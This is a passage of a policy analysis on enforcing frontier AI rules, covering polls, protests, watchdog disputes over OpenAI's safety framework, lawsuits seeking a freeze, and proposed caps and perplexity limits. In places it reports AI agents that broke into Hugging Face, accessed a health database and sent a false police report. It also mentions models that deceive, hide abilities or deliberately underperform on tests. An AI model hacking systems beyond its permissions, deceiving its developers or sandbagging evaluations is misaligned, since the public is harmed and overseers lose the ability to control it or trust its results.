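Agreement also crosses party lines. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* cites a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the tech industry's growth. Few people will tell a pollster that they put an industry's growth ahead of children, so the result is weak evidence of which rules voters would support. The White House still declared itself "categorically opposed" to Utah's bill, which a Republican had presented as a child-safety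 measure.

People can easily give an opinion on an issue without caring much about it. Gun control is a useful comparison. Polls have often found that more than 80% of Americans support background checks for all gun buyers. But when Maine and Nevada voted on such checks in 2016, after expensive campaigns on both sides, Maine rejected them with 52% against and Nevada approved them by less than one percentage point.

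A large majority in favor of AI rules might shrink in the same way after voters saw months of advertisements about lost jobs and competition with China. Legislators know this, and they may reasonably ignore a view that 80% of people hold if hardly anyone bases their vote on it.

Individual voters had more at stake over data centres than members of Olson's typical large group, because they could see the building site and expected to pay for the electricity. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won.

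A British experiment suggests the same. In a trial published in March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest on its index at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. However, signing a petition inside a survey is much easier than attending a meeting, and American voters might respond differently.

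Public pressure may not help groups that want frontier AI laws. The public seems most willing to fight over electricity, water and children, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about weapons and loss of control. A legislator could satisfy angry voters by blocking a data centre or restricting chatbots for teenagers, without doing anything about safety frameworks.

### Do protests change votes?

People usually protest where they already have support, so a link between large protests and later election results doesn't show that the protests had any effect. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues (2013) got around this by using the weather. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain, which no one controlled, kept people at home in some counties. The researchers compared counties that had at least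 a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that were just as likely to have rain at that time of year but stayed dry.

The dry counties had larger rallies and, later, stronger local Tea Party groups. In the 2010 House elections, the Republican share of the vote was about one percentage point higher there. The researchers estimated that each extra protester led to 7 to 14 extra Republican votes. Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively. One weakness of the method is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties give fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests. The researchers tested for this by repeating the analysis with rainfall on other dates.

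Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Newspapers wrote more about civil rights after such protests, especially when the police or vigilantes had attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, coverage moved towards crime and disorder.

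Wasow also used rainfall to study the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that year, which was probably enough to decide the presidential election. The range is wide, and his estimates for nonviolent protest are less reliable because they compare similar counties instead of using rainfall.

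AI protests have been much smaller than the Tea Party rallies, which hundreds of thousands of people attended. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300. At the Tea Party's estimated 14 votes per protester, 300 people would move 4,200 votes, and nobody knows whether that estimate applies to another cause in another country. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to adopt its demands. Local opposition to data centres looks more like the Tea Party than PauseAI does.

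Both studies show that protests can change votes and, in the Tea Party's case, how legislators behave. Neither measured whether protests produced a law with enforcement powers.

### Backlash and party division

Wasow's results are a warning to any movement whose members believe humanity's survival is at stake, since a few may decide that this justifies violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man formerly involved with the protest group Stop AI, *WIRED* reported. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. One serious attack on a developer's staff could still shift news coverage from the companies' conduct to the campaigners' own.

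Successful public pressure can also provoke organised opposition. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million in late August 2025, nearly two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Its founders may have been planning it anyway, but the vote had shown the industry that it could not rely on Congress.

Campaigners also depend on allies whose interests differ from theirs. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, and in October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). If Congress passed a weak law while the public was paying attention, legislators could say they had dealt with the problem, and a stronger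 bill might have to wait for the next crisis.

The greatest political danger for frontier AI rules may be that one party champions them and the other then opposes them. This happened with climate change. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found in Gallup polls that in 1997 nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats thought so, but only 42% of Republicans did.

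There are some signs of a similar split over AI. Democrats campaigned against data centres, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. President Trump compared warnings about AI to the investigations and impeachments he also calls hoaxes. Republican voters who hear this often enough may start to treat concern about AI as a Democratic opinion.

Both super PAC networks have tried to appeal to both parties by running one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised a candidate in Utah for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, while another advertisement praised a Texan as a "MAGA warrior". Such messages may win allies in both parties, but they encourage voters to judge candidates by party instead of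 by what they would do about AI.

Narrow bills have kept bipartisan support more easily than broad ones. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, many with support from both parties, while broader bills exposed disagreements about preemption and enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The enforcement powers that would make a frontier AI law effective are also among the parts most likely to divide the parties. Campaigners could pass a bill more easily without them, but it would give a developer like Larkfield little reason to change its plans.

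## How can outside groups get existing rules and promises enforced?

Campaigners who help pass a rule still depend on someone else to enforce it, such as California's attorney general for SB 53. Outside groups that thought a frontier developer had broken a promise have tried complaining to officials, suing under older laws, encouraging insiders to speak up, and embarrassing the company.

### What had OpenAI promised?

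OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the model's system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but assumed it was.

The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated High without safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted the company listing several, including automated monitoring and a programme that reserves advanced capabilities for trusted users. These mainly stop people from misusing the model. The framework also describes safeguards against misalignment, which should catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety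 policies, said that OpenAI appeared to have left out the misalignment safeguards and so might have broken SB 53.

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI said a model needed them only if it also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. A spokesperson said that indirect tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

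Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, cites page 29 of the system card, where OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher adds that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz both found the wording clear.

OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if the company had published it before the launch. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes a justification. OpenAI clarified the promise in the report that accompanied the model, so it decided what the promise meant when it already knew what keeping it would require. A judge might still side with the company, because courts tend to read laws that impose penalties in the defendant's favour, even though they often read an unclear contract against whoever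 wrote it.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, the office did not appear to have announced any action over the release, and SB 53 gives the Midas Project no way to demand an answer.

The dispute resumed in July. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy even on OpenAI's reading. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed but admitted there was room for doubt, because the definition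 refers to finding unknown software flaws "of all severity levels".

OpenAI did not say at the time whether the models were Critical. In August it announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on it until it could strengthen security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause resembles what the watchdogs had asked for, but OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and that probably did far more to cause the pause than a dispute over wording.

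State officials also reacted much faster to the attack than to the February allegation. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of 15 states had demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Officials can see that hacking another company is wrong without interpreting a framework, but a watchdog that finds a missing safeguard before any harm occurs has to persuade them that an unclear sentence in the framework matters.

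Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI several times since 2025. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* describes a 2026 letter about OpenAI's deal to buy computing hardware from Cerebras, a chip company in which OpenAI's chief executive and president had both invested. The coalition called this self-dealing. It had a stronger legal basis for its request than the Midas Project did, because the attorney general already supervised OpenAI's charitable assets and had used that power to win concessions. But his investigation of OpenAI's restructuring seems to have begun in 2024, before the coalition's first request, so the coalition doesn't appear to have prompted it.

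### Complaints that regulators have to answer

People who complain under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, are in a stronger position. They can go to court if a national authority doesn't update them on their complaint for three months, and they can have a nonprofit act for them. The best-known such group is noyb, which the privacy campaigner Max Schrems founded in Vienna.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed complaints about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that users could not freely consent to the use of their data if the only alternative was to give up the service. France's regulator fined Google €50 million within eight months. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta, took until January 2023 to fine the company €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. It was at first willing to accept Meta's main legal argument, but regulators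 from other countries overruled it. Meta then changed its legal justification for personalised advertising twice within a year, and noyb complained again.

Although noyb had a right to an answer, the Irish cases took more than four and a half years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. They were unusual in ending with a large fine. Using the regulators' own statistics, noyb calculated that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. The group has an interest in making regulators look weak, and many of those cases were presumably minor or unfounded.

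The AI Act gives the public less than this. Officials must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle complainants to a decision. But EU legislators did add the Act to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court when a breach harms consumers collectively. noyb gained this approval in 2024. An approved group might one day sue a frontier developer this way, though it would have to convince a judge that an inadequately tested model had harmed consumers or was likely to.

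### Who may sue for unfair competition?

In California, a private group can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which is also the basis of the state's own case against OpenAI. *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows suits by various public prosecutors and by anyone who has suffered an actual injury and "has lost money or property" because of the unfair competition.

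Until 2004, a plaintiff could sue without having lost anything. FindLaw's *Business & Professions Code Section 17200 Reform Proposals, Past And Future* called the old rule "a potent weapon against the business community", and some lawyers abused it by demanding settlements from hundreds of restaurants and car repair shops over trivial violations. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which required private plaintiffs to have suffered a financial or property loss and allowed only public prosecutors to sue on behalf of the general public, according to its official *Proposition Summary*.

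Advocacy groups seldom lose money in the ordinary sense. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2023, a doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to a policy of the insurer Aetna. Justice Evans wrote that such costs can count as the loss needed to sue if an organisation incurs them to further a genuine mission it already had. The ruling, as quoted by the law firm GMSR, excludes money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it. Otherwise any group could qualify to sue by hiring a lawyer.

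A private plaintiff cannot collect civil penalties under this law. But the court can make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, according to the text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Under SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general can seek a fine but not an order to stop.

A group might try to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53. California courts have sometimes let private plaintiffs use it to sue over breaches of statutes that gave them no right to sue. LawAI expected the state to enforce AB 2013, California's law on training data, through the Unfair Competition Law because AB 2013 has no enforcement section. SB 53 has one, so a developer would argue that legislators meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. No court appears to have decided whether a group can enforce SB 53 this way.

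### Four nonprofits ask for a freeze

On 12 November 2026 the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

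Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also describes agents that gained access to an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

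The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- trying to build AI as capable as people, or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could contribute to a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control.

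The California nonprofits want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day they sued. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. If a judge granted all of this, it would be a halt in the strongest sense, without any new law.

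The plaintiffs must first establish their right to sue. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. The law firm note on JD Supra lists this kind of proof among the hurdles that remained after the 2023 ruling. Proving it may be easier for a group that used to work on something else than for the Alliance for Secure AI, since the companies can argue that the Alliance would be responding to AI risks anyway.

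The nonprofits will probably have more trouble showing that the companies are breaking a law. No statute forbids building superintelligence, which is why Senator Sanders has proposed one, so the nonprofits rely on the broad ideas of unfairness and public nuisance. California judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated policy questions that they think belong to the legislature, and the legislature has already considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure. The nonprofits can reply that the legislature did not permit everything else by requiring some documents, and that courts stopped nuisances long before legislators wrote safety statutes.

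The breadth of the order is another difficulty. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers sceptical about suing to prevent a disaster that has not happened. The plaintiffs can point to some actual harm from the recent hacking incidents, but a judge worried about those could order better-secured test environments instead of a freeze. It would also be hard to tell when one system is "more capable" than another, and the order would not bind Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

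No judge had ruled on the case by mid-November. Even an unsuccessful suit could matter if it produced internal documents, but the companies will try to have this one dismissed before they have to hand over any documents.

A request for a court order can have an effect before a judge rules on it. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September asked for an order to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson then said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). OpenAI had many other reasons to pause that autumn, so the timing does not prove that Florida caused the pause.

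### What citizens can do about a polluted river

American environmental law lets outsiders sue companies that break the rules, which SB 53 does not. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, people whose interests a polluter harms can sue it for violating its permit. They must give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A court can order the polluter to stop and can fine it, and the fines can now exceed $60,000 a day for each violation. The fines go to the Treasury, but the court can make the polluter pay the plaintiffs' legal costs if they win.

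One such case shows why the right is useful when officials are reluctant. The company Laidlaw exceeded the mercury limit at its South Carolina plant 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue first, and Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could go to court. A federal judge ruled that the state had not enforced the law diligently, let the groups continue and imposed a penalty of $405,800. That was well below the roughly $1.1 million the judge thought Laidlaw had saved by breaking the rules.

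Citizen suits can also be slow. In 2010, two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil under a similar provision of the Clean Air Act over air pollution from a complex in Baytown, Texas. The company ultimately owed a $14.25 million penalty, but its appeals lasted until 2025.

The groups in both cases could prove violations from the companies' own records. A water permit sets a numerical limit, and the company must measure its discharges and report them publicly. Frontier AI laws lack most of these features. A citizen suit against Larkfield, the invented developer, might be quite simple if the company had to publish how many of its promised tests it had completed before each release. But if its framework promised "appropriate testing", a right to sue would mostly lead to years of argument over what that meant.

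### Insiders and where they take their information

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a case that began with a whistleblower report, whether under SB 53 or through the EU's anonymous tool. This is weak evidence of how often people use these channels, because the reports are confidential and California has not yet published its first yearly summary.

Most insiders whose actions are publicly known have gone to journalists. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Within days the company apologised and released former staff from the promises. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged employees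 from talking to officials. The commission has not announced any penalty.

Information leaked to the press can also reach officials. In the states' August letter to OpenAI about Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said the company had taken a week to notice the attack. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who talk to reporters. They may do it anyway because a newspaper story gets a visible response, while a confidential report may get none if the office that receives it can't discuss it.

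### Did shaming Google work?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its report on a model's safety. It called the release experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had promised to be open about how it handled severe risks and what part outsiders played. But the Seoul text contained no deadline for publishing anything and no rule on whether an experimental release counted.

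On 30 June about 60 PauseAI supporters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London offices. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They wanted Google to use an ordinary definition of deployment, and to say when it would publish safety reports and who outside the company had tested its models. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

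Google did publish a model card and a separate report on severe risks when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. The campaign may have helped. But Google had also signed the EU's code of practice by then, and SB 53 was due to take effect six weeks later, so the company would soon have needed to publish promptly anyway.

A similar argument broke out in February 2026. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems, and it scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, which led the Midas Project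 to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had again used a model before Google published its safety results, this time with SB 53 in force.

xAI had been even bolder. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. The Midas Project could catch this because xAI had promised a number and published the score. It could not make xAI withdraw the model.

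OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements within days, while Google and xAI mostly defended themselves. OpenAI lost little by dropping the agreements, and its own employees were angry about them. A company loses far more by delaying a model while competing with rivals, and few customers seem to choose a chatbot based on when its model card was published.

### Selective, expensive and hard on honest companies

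Critics of private enforcement say that groups sue the defendants who are easiest to beat or most useful for raising money. The political scientist Michael Greve argued in 1990 that environmental groups targeted private companies and largely ignored public sewage plants, which were often worse polluters. Something similar could happen with AI, because a developer that publishes almost nothing is harder to accuse. The Midas Project can examine OpenAI's promises closely because OpenAI makes detailed ones. But public enforcement is selective too. California's attorney general has sued one developer over escaped agents, although three disclosed them, and an AI Office with a few dozen evaluators has to choose its cases.

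Lawsuits are also expensive for both sides, and they can put conflicting pressure on developers, who could be sued for going too fast and then for going too slowly. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. California tries to keep worthwhile cases affordable by letting plaintiffs recover their legal costs when they win something important for the public. Groups with less money can support someone else's case. For example, the Open Markets Institute joined a brief defending AB 2013 after a district court denied a request by xAI and the company appealed.

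The most serious objection to enforcement is that it may punish the companies that disclose the most. The sentence on page 29 of OpenAI's system card was unusually candid, and it became evidence against the company. A lawyer who read the coverage might advise leaving such sentences out of future system cards.

There is some evidence that companies protect themselves in this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with no binding measures attached to its risk levels. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount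 of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while rivals raced ahead. Fear of lawsuits may explain the thin compliance document, but it is a weaker explanation for dropping the promise to pause.

Water pollution law avoids much of this problem because it requires companies to publish what they discharge and makes lying about it a crime, so a company can't protect itself by becoming vaguer. A frontier AI law could do the same by listing the tests and results that every developer must publish. It could also reduce the penalty for developers that report their own violations, so that they fare better than those that wait for a watchdog to find out.

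### When does a group need a legal right?

Outside groups have very different powers under these laws.

| Law | What an outside group can do | Can it force a decision? | Can it win a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Alert the attorney general | No | No |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Sue for an order, if it has lost money or property | Yes, from a court | No |
| EU AI Act | Complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No | No |
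| GDPR | Complain for the people affected, and help them sue an authority that does not respond | Yes, though it may take years | No, but the authority can fine |
| US Clean Water Act | Sue the polluter after 60 days' notice | Yes, from a court | Yes, for the Treasury |

If Larkfield failed to publish a safety framework, a group would hardly need any of these rights. Anyone could see that the page was missing, and putting it up would take Larkfield almost no effort, so a few news stories would probably be enough to get it published.

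An outside group could learn about the half-finished biological tests only from the engineer, unless it had a right to demand documents or could persuade an official who did. Publicity might then make Larkfield finish the tests, but waiting four weeks would cost the company $200 million. If Larkfield decided to put up with the bad press instead, only a court or a regulator could make it wait.

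## Could an enforced law slow frontier AI development?

Officials could fully enforce a disclosure law such as SB 53 without slowing AI development, because it doesn't limit how capable a company's next model can be. Some legislators want to avoid slowing it. In a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte in July 2026, Lori Trahan said that their original FRONTIER Act would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Other legislators have since proposed laws that could slow development, but none had passed by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed the July bill still waiting in a House committee. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

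### From audits to a ban

The three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. They differ in their other requirements. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further than any of them.

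| Proposal | Main requirement | New body | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Checks by independent verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | Regulator in the Commerce Department | An order blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with checks by independent verifiers | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of approval, or an order blocking the model |
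| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, and limits on capability growth if officials impose them | Regulator in the Commerce Department | A blocked release or an emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence and no systems with listed "precursor" traits | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The ban itself, and a pause in advanced development |

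The FRONTIER Act is the closest to existing state laws. Its July text defined a catastrophic risk with the same figures as SB 53 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), but its penalties were much higher. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could enforce the law alongside the federal one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one it used only internally (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*).

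The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praised it for leaving technical judgements to licensed private organisations and letting officials intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer whose models never presented such a risk could train them as fast as it liked.

The MONITOR Act would delay every release by the length of a review, but this might not slow the growth of capabilities. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finishes a new model every four months and each review takes two. Each model would reach customers two months later than it otherwise would, but they would still get a better one every four months. Reviews would slow progress only if some ended in refusal, or if developers had to spend more time and computing power on safety to pass.

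The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, require companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Two weeks before the draft came out, Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, promised civil penalties for violations in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as hacking another company.

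The SAFE draft would allow CAISI to limit growth but not require it to. An administration that wanted faster development could choose not to use this power, so Larkfield might notice no difference in pace for years after the bill became law.

**The superintelligence ban** leaves officials less choice, but it depends heavily on its list of precursor traits. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw existing systems. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress.

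### A limit on AI building AI

California legislators proposed more specific limits on 7 December, the first day of their new session. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two limits that would take effect on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

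A law could cap the share of a company's computing power that it may use for frontier research. Suppose that Larkfield uses 60% for research and the cap is 40%. It would have to cut its research computing by a third. But if it doubled its total computing power every year, its research computing would return to the old level in about seven months, because the cap is a percentage. The cap would delay Larkfield without changing how fast its research computing grew after the initial cut. It would also give Larkfield a reason to serve more customers, since the computing power it used for them would raise the amount it could use for research.

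The other limit is a waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights. During that period, the developer could test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security, but not to automate frontier research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, while its chief executive wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters.

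The effect of a wait depends on how much each model speeds up research. Suppose again that Larkfield finishes a model every four months (120 days) and, without a wait, would use it in its own research immediately. During the wait, its researchers have to use the previous model.

| Wait | Research lost if each model makes work 30% faster | Research lost if each model makes work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
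| 14 days | 3% | 6% |
| 60 days | 12% | 25% |
| 90 days | 17% | 38% |

On these hypothetical figures, a two-week wait would hardly matter, but a 90-day wait could matter a great deal if AI were doing most of the research. The wait would therefore slow a company most when self-improvement was fastest, which is when supporters of the wait most want it to. But if Larkfield already spent two weeks testing each model before using it internally, the 14-day rule would add no delay.

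Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to be ruinous.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that SB 27 could also lead to limits on capabilities themselves, which officials could change over time. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried about officials implementing it badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that this makes the risk worth taking.

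### Can perplexity measure capability?

Limiting the growth of capabilities requires a way to measure them. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

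A language model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. If it assigned the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model reads four pieces of text and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a law might forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity until they prove that their safeguards work.

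Perplexity has some advantages as a legal measure. It takes little computing power to calculate, and it tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. Developers can often predict it before a large training run, so an official could tell Larkfield, before it built a planned model, that the model would cross the limit. However, all developers would have to measure perplexity on the same unpublished text, because a model trained on that text would predict it unusually well. They would also have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into pieces.

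Perplexity is much harder to relate to human ability, because people are surprisingly bad at predicting the next token. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that even a fairly small model from 2020 outperformed their human participants, though it was far worse than people at most useful work. To set a limit, officials would have to estimate which dangerous abilities tend to appear at each level of perplexity, since comparing a model's perplexity with a person's would not be enough.

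Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate with others on measurement. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

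The last objection may be the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If Larkfield reached the perplexity limit, it could switch its computing power to that kind of training and keep making its models more capable without improving their measured perplexity. The limit would also be easier to game than most tests, because the company would want its model to look worse. It could release a version that predicted text slightly badly but still performed well at everything customers cared about.

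Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his objections don't depend on his employer. They are reasons not to use perplexity alone. A regulator could combine it with tests of hacking, biology and AI research, so that a developer would have to disguise several things at once. Those tests have a similar weakness, since a company or even a model might deliberately do badly on them.

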